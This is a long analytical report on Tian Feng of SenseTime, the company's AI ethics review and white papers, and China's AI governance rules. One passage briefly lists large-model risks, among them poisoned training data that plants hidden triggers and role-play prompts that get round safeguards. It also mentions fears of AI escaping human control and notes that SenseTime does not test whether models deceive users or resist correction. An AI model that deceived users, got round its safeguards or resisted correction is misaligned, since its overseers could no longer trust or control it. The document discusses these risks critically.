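# Tian Feng (田丰) of SenseTime on AI governance, ethics and industry policy in China

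## Tian Feng's career and his post at SenseTime

Tian Feng (田丰) is a Chinese writer and speaker on the AI industry. In the early 2020s he headed the Intelligence Industry Research Institute (智能产业研究院) at SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company that first became known for face recognition. Before that he ran a similar institute at Alibaba Cloud. By January 2026 he was signing his articles as dean of the 快思慢想研究院, roughly the "Thinking Fast and Slow Research Institute". Other people share his name, including a sociologist at Fudan University, so the job title given with a quotation is the best way to tell who said it.

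Tian's statements matter because of the company he spoke for. He is not a regulator, and his biographies credit him with no technical work on safety. *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022), a report on SenseTime's ethics work that Tian co-wrote, says that the company passes its research findings on AI ethics to government departments. By 2025 the chair of SenseTime's ethics committee was joint leader of the AI governance group in China's national body for AI standards, according to the company's ethics brochure, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025). SenseTime therefore tells the public much the same things about safe AI as it tells the people who write the rules. In these texts, most of what an English-speaking reader would look for under "AI safety" appears under ethics (伦理) and governance (治理).

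### Career and dates

The fullest account of Tian's career is a speaker biography, in Chinese and English, from SingCham Shanghai, the Shanghai chapter of the Singapore chamber of commerce. It describes him as founding dean of both the Alibaba Cloud institute and the SenseTime institute, and as the author of 11 books, including *New Infrastructure* and *Cloud Strategy*. CUHK's *Mr. Feng TIAN*, a biography from a conference at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has the same English text word for word, so the two pages count as one source. The wording most likely came from Tian or his office.

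Neither biography dates any of his jobs. The firmest date for the SenseTime post is November 2022, when the company's ethics report listed him first of its three authors, with the title of dean. The chamber's page dates from roughly between 2022 and early 2024, because its Chinese text names Tian as secretary-general of an alliance that SenseTime helped to found in 2022 and describes a fellow speaker's book, which Wiley published in 2024, as forthcoming. He therefore joined SenseTime before November 2022 and was still there at some point between 2022 and early 2024. He had presumably left by the end of January 2026, when he used only his new title. Any article that gives him a SenseTime title after early 2024 needs checking against its own date.

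His biographies also list him as co-director of a centre for computational law and AI ethics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. SenseTime says it founded the centre jointly with the university in March 2021. A company photo caption from July 2023 names Ji Weidong, a law professor at the university, as the centre's director and does not mention Tian. Both titles could be correct if the company and the university each had a head at the centre, but SenseTime does not explain the arrangement. In September 2022 the two partners met to start the centre's research projects for 2022–2023.

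Very little is known about the 快思慢想研究院 beyond its name, which includes the title of the Taiwanese edition of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *马斯克未来启示,“十五五”AI新趋势与新动能*, Tian answers questions from a company that he identifies only as one of the world's 500 largest, and he closes with a notice for his own book on AI in business. That looks like the work of a consultant or commentator. He does not say who owns or pays for the institute, or whether anyone else works there, so it could be a registered organisation or a name for his own practice. The article ends with a note that the views are personal, so his forecasts for 2026 should be read as his own and not as SenseTime policy.

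### Advisory posts

The biographies credit Tian with a long list of outside roles. The Chinese version is longer than the English one and includes several posts that the English leaves out. Together they claim the following:

- **Government and state media:** member of national research groups, including one or more at the Ministry of Science and Technology; core expert for the Outlook think tank of the Xinhua news agency and for the AI research institute of People's Daily Online.
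- **International bodies:** invited expert of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum; secretary-general of the Tech4SDG alliance, which promotes the use of technology for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- **Industry and research bodies:** core expert for the Internet Society of China, the China Digital Economy 100 and the Shanghai association for AI technology; deputy dean of the Shanghai AI Research Institute; seats on committees for the metaverse and for the China Science Fiction Convention.
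- **Teaching and media:** visiting professor at Singapore Management University's business school, the China Europe International Business School, the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business and a research institute of Shanghai Jiao Tong University; visiting professor for an accountancy body; commentator for Tencent News.

These claims come from Tian or his hosts, and some carry more weight than others. "Expert" can mean a working member of a drafting group or a name on a list of possible speakers, and the biographies do not make clear which is meant. The ministry post would matter most to a student of policy, but the biographies give no project, year or result for it. The alliance itself is easier to check. SenseTime reported in 2022 that it had founded Tech4SDG with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a Singapore-based AI institute and others, and that the alliance had more than 40 member organisations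 in nine Asian countries and regions. Tian's position there was therefore partly an extension of his job.

### SenseTime's business

Tang Xiao'ou, a professor of information engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), founded SenseTime in late 2014 with Xu Li, now its chief executive, and others. The speaker's note for Tang's 2019 talk in CUHK's *Living with AI for a Day* describes the company as focused on computer vision (software that interprets images) and deep learning. Face recognition was an early product. In 2018 and 2019, by SenseTime's account, it sold banks systems that match a face to an identity and check that a live person is in front of the camera. It also sold a medical-imaging platform and helped draft an international standard for face recognition. By 2022 its business had four parts, serving companies, cities, consumers and carmakers.

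The company then turned to generative AI, where it had an advantage in computing power. Since 2018 it had spent billions of yuan a year on its own infrastructure, including 5.6 billion yuan on the first phase of a data centre in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime eyes explosive GAI growth* (2024). A SenseTime representative explained there that no linked computing system on the market had been large enough for the company's needs.

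The change shows in SenseTime's accounts. *商汤*, a running file on the company by the Chinese technology outlet DoNews, puts revenue at about 3.4 billion yuan in 2023, 3.77 billion in 2024 and 5.015 billion in 2025, up 32.9% on the year before. Generative AI brought in 77% of revenue in the first half of 2025. SenseTime still lost money in 2025, though its adjusted loss shrank by more than half. It therefore has a direct commercial interest in how strictly China regulates generative AI, and its statements on governance have to be read with that in mind.

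### The US sanctions

The US also imposed two sets of restrictions on SenseTime over its face-recognition business. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department listed 28 Chinese organisations at once, including police bodies in Xinjiang and several other AI and camera companies. It accused them of taking part in human-rights abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including mass detention and high-technology surveillance. SenseTime said that it was deeply disappointed by the decision, that it obeyed the law wherever it worked, and that it was developing a code of ethics for AI.

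The US Treasury imposed the second measure on 10 December 2021, while SenseTime was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. It added the company to a list of firms that it ties to China's military-industrial complex, which bars Americans from investing in their shares. The Treasury said that a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen had developed face-recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs, and had advertised this ability in patent applications. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded, saying that they rested on a basic misunderstanding of the company and that it had been caught up in geopolitical tension. It postponed the share sale, then completed it without American investors and listed on 30 December 2021.

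The denial was general and gave no explanation of the patent applications, the most concrete part of the Treasury's case. A patent application shows that a company thought of a use and wanted to protect it, but not that police ever used the product. The allegation about design therefore has firmer support than any claim about a particular deployment.

SenseTime formally set up its AI ethics and governance committee in January 2020, three months after the Entity List decision. In its 2022 report, the company presents the committee as a response to AI's ethical risks and to national policy, since the Chinese government had created a national committee on the ethics of science and technology in October 2019. The sanctions may also have played a part, but the dates alone cannot show how much. The same report dates the start of SenseTime's ethics research to 2019, while in its 2025 brochure the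 company says it published a set of ethical principles in 2017. The brochure's history of this work from 2017 to 2025 omits the US measures and the accusations behind them.

### What the institute could and could not do

Large Chinese technology companies commonly have a policy and industry institute as well as engineering laboratories. The word 研究院 covers both, which can mislead foreign readers. Tian's institute at SenseTime studied industries and policy, and one of its staff, Gong Chao, had the title of director of research on technology policy and ethics. It was separate from SenseTime's scientific research institute, whose deputy head was a company vice president.

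Such an institute writes reports, sends speakers to conferences and maintains contact with officials and universities. By late 2022 SenseTime had published white papers on sustainable AI, governance and education, and a collection of cases on AI in the pandemic. It was also applying with several universities for state-funded research projects on the ethics of technology. The company wrote that it wanted partners because it was a business and not a specialist in ethics research.

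The best-known venue for speeches of this kind is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual trade fair and AI policy forum in Shanghai. Outside specialists such as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) attend to judge the state of China's AI sector. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech in 2025 (City News Service, *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance*, 2025), and SenseTime was listed among that year's exhibitors, along with Google, Huawei and Alibaba (China Daily, 2025). SenseTime also holds its own events at WAIC. In July 2021, its forum brought together entrepreneurs, academics and government officials to discuss a "sustainable AI ecosystem" (SenseTime, 2021).

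Others at SenseTime made the decisions about products. Xu Li is responsible for strategy, business development and daily operations, according to SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* page. The ethics committee, which answered to the board, decided ethical questions. In 2022 it had four company executives, with backgrounds in technology, engineering, law and ethics, and two outside experts. Through the committee's review system, the company could reject a proposed product, halt one in development or withdraw one already on sale. SenseTime's 2022 description of the committee's structure did not include the institute.

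The credits of the same report are in order of rank, with a steering committee of eight SenseTime executives and two professors at the top and Tian below them, among the authors. This fits with him helping to explain the company's policy and perhaps to word it. He may have had informal influence on executives that the credits don't show, but nothing suggests that he could stop a sale.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, one of the two professors, was a more important link between SenseTime and the state than Tian, an institute dean with a place in a ministry research group. Xue has chaired the national expert committee on AI governance since March 2019 and joined SenseTime's board as an independent director in December 2021. SenseTime describes his role as giving independent advice, but a leading government adviser on AI governance still sits on the board of a company subject to the resulting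 rules.

The ethics report of November 2022 lists Tian as an author, so he shares responsibility for its contents. Two months earlier, SenseTime had published its white paper on AI governance, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* (2022), in the name of the ethics committee. The white paper's wording is the company's, but it is evidence of the position Tian represented in public.

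## The 2022 white paper: developing and governing AI together

The white paper is credited to Tian and Hu Zhengkun, SenseTime's head of research on AI ethics and governance. Tian presented it at WAIC in September 2022. According to SenseTime (2022), he told the audience that it was time to put AI governance into practice and that companies should use technical checks to make their work more transparent.

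Tian had also co-written two earlier reports on the subject. In the first, from June 2020, SenseTime grouped its principles under ethics, public benefit, industry and trustworthiness, and devoted many pages to its own products. Tian and his co-authors also praised OpenAI for preventing misuse by publishing only a reduced version of its language model GPT-2, although OpenAI had released the full model in November 2019. The second report, which SenseTime (2021) launched in Singapore in November 2021, introduced balanced development (平衡发展), the position that society should develop and govern AI at the same time.

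### The case for balance

Xu Li, SenseTime's chief executive, summarizes the argument in a quotation that opens a chapter of the white paper. He says that governing AI too early may hold it back, while waiting too long may bring disaster and also makes later governance more expensive. Tian and Hu compare development to a car's engine and governance to its steering wheel.

They argue that AI companies need room to experiment because the industry is young and its markets and business models are still unsettled. But technologies with many uses also upset social relations as they raise output, and Tian and Hu expect AI to do this more than any earlier one, because systems that learn from data follow rules that people do not yet understand. They conclude that governance is in the industry's own interest, because distrust will slow AI's spread unless people agree soon on how to use it.

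The point about trust is the strongest part of the case, since it gives a company a commercial reason to accept rules. The case is weaker on timing, because Xu warns against two mistakes but offers no way to tell which one a government is making. The problem resembles the Collingridge dilemma in technology policy: early on, nobody understands a technology's harms well enough to regulate it, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change easily. Testing and disclosure can reduce that early ignorance, but Xu's concern about early rules is lost growth, which points towards lighter rules. The white paper's requests to policymakers lean the same way. Tian and Hu ask for a fairly relaxed environment for industry and a larger role in policymaking for the people who carry out AI governance. They also want shared definitions and compatible standards across countries.

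In the 2021 report, SenseTime supports the argument with examples from medicine and engineering. Chemists synthesised aspirin in 1897, and it saved lives for decades before scientists explained in 1971 how it works. Tian and his co-authors conclude that people may use a technology before they fully understand it, provided that they watch the results. They add that even laypeople can very easily judge whether those results are good or bad. The aspirin example supports the first claim much better than the second. A biased system's mistakes can look like bad luck to each person affected, and the pattern appears only when someone counts errors across thousands of people.

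### Three principles and a claim about rights

Balanced development rests on three principles, which SenseTime has kept since 2021:

- **Human-centred (以人为本):** seek moral agreement between cultures, respect countries' differences in history and development, protect human rights and personal information, and apply technology without bias.
- **Controllable (技术可控):** people develop AI, it serves them and it stays under their control. The people who control a system bear the ethical responsibility for its use.
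- **Sustainable (可持续发展):** support the lasting development of society, the economy, culture and the environment, and stay open to cooperation and new forms of governance.

The 2022 white paper defines "controllable" only as human control. The 2021 report had also defined it as legal compliance and, above all, as China's independent control of core technology. Under this heading, SenseTime described adapting its software to chips from the Chinese makers Cambricon and Hygon, and testing chips from Huawei. This work was a business necessity for a company under US export restrictions, but it has little to do with whether a person can stop a machine.

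The 2021 report's table of contents also calls the right to development the greatest "social responsibility and human right", though the heading inside drops "human right". As support, Tian and his co-authors cite China's record of lifting 850 million people out of poverty and a UN declaration that development is an inalienable right. They attribute the declaration to the Human Rights Council in 2019, but the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1986.

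The objection is that ranking one right above the others settles conflicts between them in advance. A surveillance system may make a city richer and more efficient while taking away some residents' privacy or freedom. If development is the greatest right, it takes priority however much those residents lose. The 1986 declaration treats human rights as indivisible and counts violations of civil and political rights among the obstacles to development, so it does not support such a ranking.

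SenseTime's best reply would be that "greatest" means most urgent. The report counts 800 million people who go hungry and 1.5 billion without modern electricity, and a privacy law does little for someone with nothing to eat. It also lists privacy and the protection of vulnerable groups under the human-centred principle, so SenseTime did not mean to give those up. This argument is convincing for food and electricity, but much less so for face-recognition gates on the Chengdu metro or augmented-reality navigation in a shopping centre, which the report also presents as good practice. The right to development also belongs to individuals and peoples, so a company cannot claim it as a reason for lighter rules.

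### Stages and levels

Tian and Hu divide the history of AI governance into three stages. From 2016, companies and governments mostly discussed principles. The white paper cites a study of 84 documents on AI ethics, 88% of which appeared after 2016. From 2020 the discussion moved to policy, beginning with the European Commission's proposal to regulate AI by risk. The third stage, technical verification, began in 2022. That year Singapore released AI Verify, an open-source toolkit for testing AI governance, and Spain and the Commission announced a trial sandbox in which companies could test systems under a regulator's supervision.

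Technical verification here means finding out through practice whether principles, policies and standards can work, and using software tools to check whether companies follow them. The scheme oversimplifies the history, because testing did not replace lawmaking in 2022. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and China was still writing basic rules on ethics review in 2026. The scheme also makes SenseTime look good, since the company sells AI and builds its own testing tools.

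The white paper then ranks what governance should achieve, from the lowest level to the highest:

| Level | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Functional (可用) | Meet the functional and performance needs of its use |
| Reliable (可靠) | Be secure and robust enough for the place where it runs, and for continued operation |
| Controllable (可控) | Protect people's will and rights, and keep them in control of the system |
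| Trustworthy (可信) | Conform to human values and ethics in its design and use |

The order makes engineering sense, since an unreliable system can hardly be trustworthy. The risk is that a team working through the levels in order would reach ethics last, after spending most of its money. SenseTime avoids this by reviewing ethical questions before development starts.

In English, SenseTime says it aims for AI that is "responsible and verifiable". The Chinese term for "verifiable", 可评估, is weaker and means that someone can assess the system. SenseTime's requirements include a risk review before launch, technical logs throughout a system's life and objective evidence that the system meets governance requirements. They do not oblige the company to show that evidence to outsiders.

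### How the ethics review works

According to the 2021 report, outsiders must hold at least a third of the seats on the ethics committee. The committee has two outside members out of six, which is the minimum. They cannot hold any other post at the company or have ties that could affect their judgment. The published descriptions don't include a voting rule, but under a simple majority the four executives could outvote them.

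Reviewers grade each product by its effect on the safety of the final product, personal rights, fair markets, public safety and the environment.

| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| E0, no risk | Contains no machine learning and has no AI function |
| E1, low risk | Has no obvious effect on the five |
| E2, medium risk | Has an important but indirect or potential effect |
| E3, high risk | Bears directly on them |
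| E4, banned | Departs from SenseTime's ethical principles or breaks the law |

The 2025 brochure gives the fullest account of the steps. At project approval, the business team opens a case on an internal platform and fills in a checklist about the design. The ethics staff then assign a grade and specify what the team must show during development. A team with an E4 design must change or drop it. Before release, the team submits the required information, and the product goes on sale only if it passes. Otherwise, the team fixes the problems and applies again. After release, the ethics staff follow up on every E3 product and a selection of E2 products, and may ask the team for documents or help surveying customers and users.

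The grades are based on 36 indicators, which SenseTime described in its November 2022 report. They include whether the training data represent the people concerned, whether users gave express consent and whether the system has an emergency stop. Separate procedures cover personal data and algorithm security. For example, engineers attack a model with deliberately misleading inputs to see whether it fails.

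The white paper's example of ethical design is SenseRobot (元萝卜), a home robot that SenseTime launched in August 2022 to teach children Chinese chess. It sees the board through a camera and moves the pieces with a mechanical arm. The case study reads more like an advertisement than a review. It describes 26 levels of play, official grading tests and fun for the whole family, but not what the camera records, where the images go or what the arm does when a child's hand is in the way.

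SenseTime gives the robot no grade, so the grade here is inferred from the definitions. E0 is impossible because the robot uses deep learning. E1 is hard to defend for a robot with a camera and a moving arm beside a child. The choice between E2 and E3 depends on whether the robot affects safety directly, and an arm that can touch a child seems direct enough. In July 2022, a few weeks before the launch, a chess robot at a Moscow tournament broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. E3 is therefore the better fit, though SenseTime could argue for E2 if the arm were too weak to hurt anyone. The grade matters because E3, unlike E2, guarantees checks after sale. The definitions are vaguest at the boundary between E2 and E3, where a business team has the most to gain from a lower grade.

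### Rejections and the banned grade

SenseTime has published figures on results only once, in the 2021 report, where it said that it had reviewed every new product proposal since the system began and refused 10% of them. If that is accurate, the review was more than a formality. But the report doesn't give the number of proposals, so 10% could be two products or two hundred. It also doesn't give the reasons for refusal or make clear whether a refused team could return with a changed design. Neither the 2022 reports nor the 2025 brochure updates the figure, and none of them names a product that the company halted or withdrew.

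Tian and Hu explain why such systems fail in companies generally. Business teams see no short-term gain and stop taking the work seriously, the work overlaps with that of data-security staff, and nobody agrees on standards. They cite an IBM study in which more than half of the organisations had endorsed ethical principles and fewer than a quarter had put them into practice.

The banned grade, E4, matters most for a company that the US government accuses of helping to identify Uyghurs. A program that picked out members of an ethnic minority for the police would conflict with SenseTime's rules on human rights and bias, so on a plain reading it belongs in E4. A product can also be banned for breaking the law, but that offers little protection when the state is the customer and permits the use. The decision then depends on how the company interprets its own principles. Under one of them, staff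 must also respect countries' different histories and cultures, which a manager could use to justify a sale.

The Commerce Department's accusations predate the committee, so they are not evidence that its review failed. SenseTime could still do more to show that the E4 grade is meaningful. The 2022 reports and the 2025 brochure contain no example of an E4 product. The company could say that it would ban ethnic identification for policing without conceding that it had ever built such a system.

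### Discrimination or a technical fault?

Tian and Hu complain in the white paper that users misunderstand AI, and that some treat a temporary technical problem as a lasting governance problem. In their example, a newly installed system recognises people poorly at first, and users take this for algorithmic discrimination.

The best-known measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The rate of false negatives, or failures to recognise the right person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false positives, or matches with the wrong person, often differed by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. Many algorithms had the highest false positive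 rates for African and East Asian faces and the lowest for Eastern European ones. For a number of algorithms from China the pattern reversed, with low rates for East Asian faces.

These results support Tian and Hu on one narrow point, that a single failure does not prove discrimination. When a gate fails to open for a legitimate user, the error is a false negative. Group differences are smaller for false negatives than for false positives, and bad lighting or a poor photograph may be the cause. But NIST ran finished algorithms on stored photographs, so early problems after installation cannot explain the group differences in false positives. The victim of a false positive may also not notice the error until the system lets a stranger into an account or gives the police the wrong name.

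The Chinese results suggest that developers can narrow the gaps, perhaps with more varied training data. The gaps are therefore a technical fault, and they are also discriminatory while they last. The white paper lists biased training data as a cause of algorithmic discrimination, which makes the complaint about users harder to understand. SenseTime could show whether its own products have these gaps by publishing error rates by group. For the Chengdu metro, it gave only an overall false-recognition rate of one in a million.

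### The committee in 2025 and the state's new role

By December 2025 the committee had a chair (SenseTime vice president Zhang Wang), internal and outside members, a secretariat and specialist working groups. The brochure does not give the number of members. The company has kept the three principles, four levels and five grades from 2022 and added rules for suppliers, sending data abroad and the safety of large models.

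The rules for product design have changed more. The 2022 list had eight, beginning with respect for human rights and including a separate "no bias" rule. The 2025 list has seven. It adds intellectual property, a pressing subject for a company that trains generative AI, and moves bias into a rule on data quality. It also replaces human rights with personal rights that people "enjoy by law", such as privacy and reputation. Human rights remain part of the human-centred principle, but the design rule now covers only rights granted by law. This makes the rule easier for reviewers to apply but gives people less protection where the law is weak.

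Outside checks on the reviews have grown slowly. In January 2025 SenseTime passed a trial certification that the science ministry and the market regulator ran for ethics committees. The certification covers how a company manages its reviews and does not re-examine individual decisions. SenseTime also plans to publish reports on its ethics reviews in 2026 or 2027. If the reports include the number of refusals and the reasons for them, outsiders will have a basis for judging the reviews for the first time.

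The government has meanwhile made this kind of review mandatory. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that ten departments issued trial measures in the spring of 2026. The measures, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, require companies whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up a committee with experts in technology, applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend an ordinary review meeting. The committee normally decides within 30 days and checks approved projects again at least once a year.

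Some work also needs a second review by experts appointed by the authorities. China Electronics News lists three kinds: systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise or steer public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where there are safety or health risks. Face recognition for the police does not clearly fall under any of them. The measures waive the second review where another procedure, such as the filing of generative AI services, already makes ethics a condition of approval. They do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an English translation, states that companies must.

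Companies must register their committees on a national platform and report to it every year. They must also provide a channel for complaints about violations. Officials can therefore check SenseTime's committee in a way they could not in 2022. SenseTime's customers and the people its cameras record gain much less, because the measures do not require anyone to publish a review.

A pilot programme followed in May. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the reasons for it. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, the pilot was to run from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in one or two cities in each participating province. The cities were to test the review procedures on real projects, try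 out certification of ethics management and help turn what worked into more than five standards. Each province needed to hold only three expert reviews of high-risk work during the six months.

The thinking behind the pilot is close to balanced development. In an interview published by China Daily (2026), Zeng Tieyong, who directs a centre for mathematical AI at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University, argued that clear baseline rules leave companies room to innovate and prevent excessive regulation. Zeng emphasises clarity more than Xu Li did, and a regulator can provide clarity early. Whether the pilot does so depends partly on whether the cities report honestly. They submit their own summaries for evaluation, and cities that do well receive publicity, favourable policies and funding, which gives them a reason to report success.

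## The large-model white paper and China's generative AI rules

SenseTime built its ethics review around products with a fixed task, such as opening a gate or reading a medical scan. Large models answer almost any request, so the company had to expand the review. In July 2023 SenseTime published *日日新，思无邪*, a white paper on the ethics of large models that was also the ethics committee's annual report. The title joins two phrases from the Confucian classics, roughly "new every day" and "thoughts without evil". The first is also the Chinese name of SenseNova, the family of models SenseTime had launched that April.

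Tian's institute produced the white paper with the Shanghai Jiao Tong University centre that he co-directed, according to his biographies. Tian and Hu Zhengkun wrote it, as they had the 2022 white paper, and the editorial board consisted of Xue Lan, Ji Weidong and seven SenseTime executives. Only Tian signed the opening letter to people who work on large models, so the letter is better evidence of his own views in 2023 than the rest of the paper, which is a company text he co-wrote.

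### Three-dimensional alignment

In AI research, alignment (对齐) usually means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. Tian extends the word to three relationships and calls the result three-dimensional alignment (三维对齐):

- **People and machines (人机对齐):** a system's goals match its user's intentions, and its ethics match human values, social customs, law and policy.
- **People and people (人人对齐):** cultures, regions and countries at different stages of development arrive at one system of values, based on mutual respect, tolerance and understanding.
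- **People, technology and the environment (人类、科技与环境对齐):** technology companies follow environmental ethics, use energy sustainably and protect nature for later generations.

Alignment between people and machines is the only kind that fits the usual sense of the word, and the only kind for which Tian describes a working method. Developers look for bias in the training data and in the ways people use a product, and they keep a checklist of risks. They also collect problems during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and use them to correct the model and add to the checklist. This is ordinary quality control, which suits faults that people can see but works less well when raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, a problem Tian does not discuss.

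The letter's title appeals to "universal human values" (人类普适价值观), but Tian names few values beyond respect, tolerance and understanding. He cites Samuel Huntington's division of the world into eight civilisations to show how far values differ, then looks to the United Nations to reconcile them. He hopes that its Global Digital Compact, still under negotiation when he wrote, will provide a common framework. Member states adopted the compact in September 2024. This approach lets governments decide which values count as universal and gives little say to people who disagree with their own government.

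Tian also wants systems to follow law and policy, which vary by country, but he offers no rule for cases where these conflict with shared values. In China the law takes precedence, and the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values".

On the environment, Tian cites the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and China's carbon targets. The white paper does not state how much electricity or water SenseNova uses. Its later chapters do not discuss the three dimensions, and their principles come from a more practical list of risks.

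### Which risks the white paper covers

SenseTime's analysis begins with developers' shift from building a separate model for each task to adapting one base model for many tasks. A fault in the base model can therefore spread to every product built on it. Open-ended tasks also make it hard to predict what could go wrong, and extra safeguards may reduce a model's performance.

The white paper then lists these risks:

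- false statements that sound convincing, known as hallucinations;
- poisoned training data, which can plant a hidden trigger for wrong answers;
- confusing questions that break a model's logic;
- role-play and other prompts that get around its safeguards;
- leaks of personal data or business secrets from the training data;
- fraud and cyberattacks;
- social harms, including lost jobs and violations of copyright.

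The list does not include loss of human control, though Tian and Hu report that others worry about it. They mention the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that wants the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, and the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the largest models. By 7 July the letter had more than 33,000 signatures.

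The white paper does not answer either appeal directly. SenseTime extends the open letter's phrase about an out-of-control race to regulation, arguing that neither technology nor governance should fall into one. It also asks policymakers to concentrate on risks that have already occurred or been observed, which would largely exclude loss of control until it had begun.

The omission was easier to defend in 2023, when most chatbots did little more than produce text. Some prominent Chinese academics now rank the risks differently. In September 2026 Liu Yuanchun, president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, ranked the question of whether AI could escape human control first among the problems for AI law and governance, Yicai reported in *刘元春：为什么说AI治理的关口必须前移* (2026).

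SenseTime responds to its list with seven principles: good data and privacy, prevention of false and harmful content, respect for copyright, security and robustness, transparency, ethical conduct, and accountability. Human control is missing here too, although "controllable" is one of the company's three general principles.

The copyright principle also fails to address the use of artists' work as training data. Tian and Hu illustrate the risk with an AI system that learned a Disney illustrator's style from 32 pictures. The illustrator's complaint is about the pictures used to train the model, but both of the principle's remedies, watermarks and licences, concern the works that AI generates. SenseTime says elsewhere that it follows licences and copyright rules when it collects training data for SenseNova.

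### How SenseTime tests and filters SenseNova

SenseTime applies safeguards to the data, the models and the content. Staff approve data sources, then clean the data and remove wrong, poisoned or sensitive material. Software and human reviewers label what remains. When a model produces sensitive content, engineers use the conditions that led to it as training examples for the filter.

The company tests the finished models with large question sets and with people who try to make them fail. For the chatbot SenseChat, raters score the quality of the answers and count errors of fact, logic and relevance. Testers also reword questions and add irrelevant material to see whether the answers stay consistent. The tests for harmful or private content vary by product:

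| Product | Output | Tests for harmful or private content |
|---|---|---|
| SenseChat | Text | Leading prompts on politically and ethically sensitive subjects, and prompts meant to extract private data |
| SenseMirage | Images | Politically and ethically sensitive prompts, and a check for copies of training images |
| SenseAvatar | Videos of digital humans | Security of processing, and confidentiality of the data |
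| SenseSpace | 3D scenes | Protection of data, and the ability to edit private scenes |
| SenseThings | 3D objects | Politically and ethically sensitive inputs |

The weakest entry is SenseAvatar, which makes realistic videos of people and can obviously be used to impersonate them. The white paper lists fraud with synthetic characters as a risk, but the tests it describes for SenseAvatar cover lip movements, background noise and data security. They do not include an attempt to imitate someone without consent. SenseTime also does not describe testing any of the five products for whether a model would deceive its users or resist correction.

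After release, filters and human reviewers check what users type and what the models produce. Generated content is visibly labeled as synthetic and carries a hidden watermark that allows SenseTime to trace it.

SenseTime concludes that SenseNova handles risk well compared with the main models worldwide, but it gives no scores. It says it shares the results only with selected recipients, for safety reasons. Withholding a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards is reasonable, but withholding a failure rate is much less reasonable. The same white paper gives many percentages for the safety tools that SenseTime supplies to others. For example, it puts the accuracy of the company's fake-image detector above 99% on standard datasets. It also says that banks already use the company's detection system.

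### From the algorithm rules to approval

China regulated recommendation algorithms before it regulated chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi of the law firm Han Kun, traces the system to rules that took effect in March 2022. Those rules cover services that select, rank or generate content for users. They ban unreasonable price discrimination and require a way to turn off personalised recommendations. Providers whose algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a safety assessment and file the algorithm (备案) with the internet regulator. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023.

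The Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, the day after SenseNova's launch. The draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues translated into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was strict about training data and the accuracy of model output. The final measures, which seven departments issued together in July, were much milder. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), Kawashima Fujio of Kobe University describes the change as a sudden turn towards innovation.

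Two changes mattered most to companies. The draft had covered development as well as public services, but the final text exempts research and internal use that does not reach the public in mainland China. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin, also of Han Kun, expected this to make compliance much easier during model development, as they wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023). The final text also dropped the draft's own fines, as PwC China noted in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first order a correction, and they can suspend a service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

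SenseChat was one of the first services to go through the new system. It was still open only to invited testers when the white paper appeared in July. At the end of August, SenseTime was among the first eight companies and institutions to open approved models to the Chinese public, according to Asian Legal Business. That was about two weeks after the measures took effect, so officials either reviewed the models quickly or began reviewing them before then.

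A later official guide from Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the standard route for a new model. A service like SenseChat would pass through these steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the internet regulator and obtains the forms.
2. It assesses the model and prepares a safety report, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
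3. It gives officials test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it or corrects the documents and applies again.
5. The national regulator repeats both checks. If it is satisfied, it issues a number and publishes it. Otherwise the company has to start again.

"Filing" is a misleading name for this procedure, which is effectively a licence, because a large model with influence over public opinion needs approval before launch. Under the 2022 rules, by contrast, a provider files its algorithm within ten working days after the service starts, which is close to ordinary registration. A company that only connects its service to an approved model registers the service and does not submit a safety report.

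The accounts without filters are the most useful part of the procedure because they let officials see whether a model is safe by itself or only because of its filter. Readers cannot tell this from SenseTime's white paper.

### What Tian and SenseTime asked for

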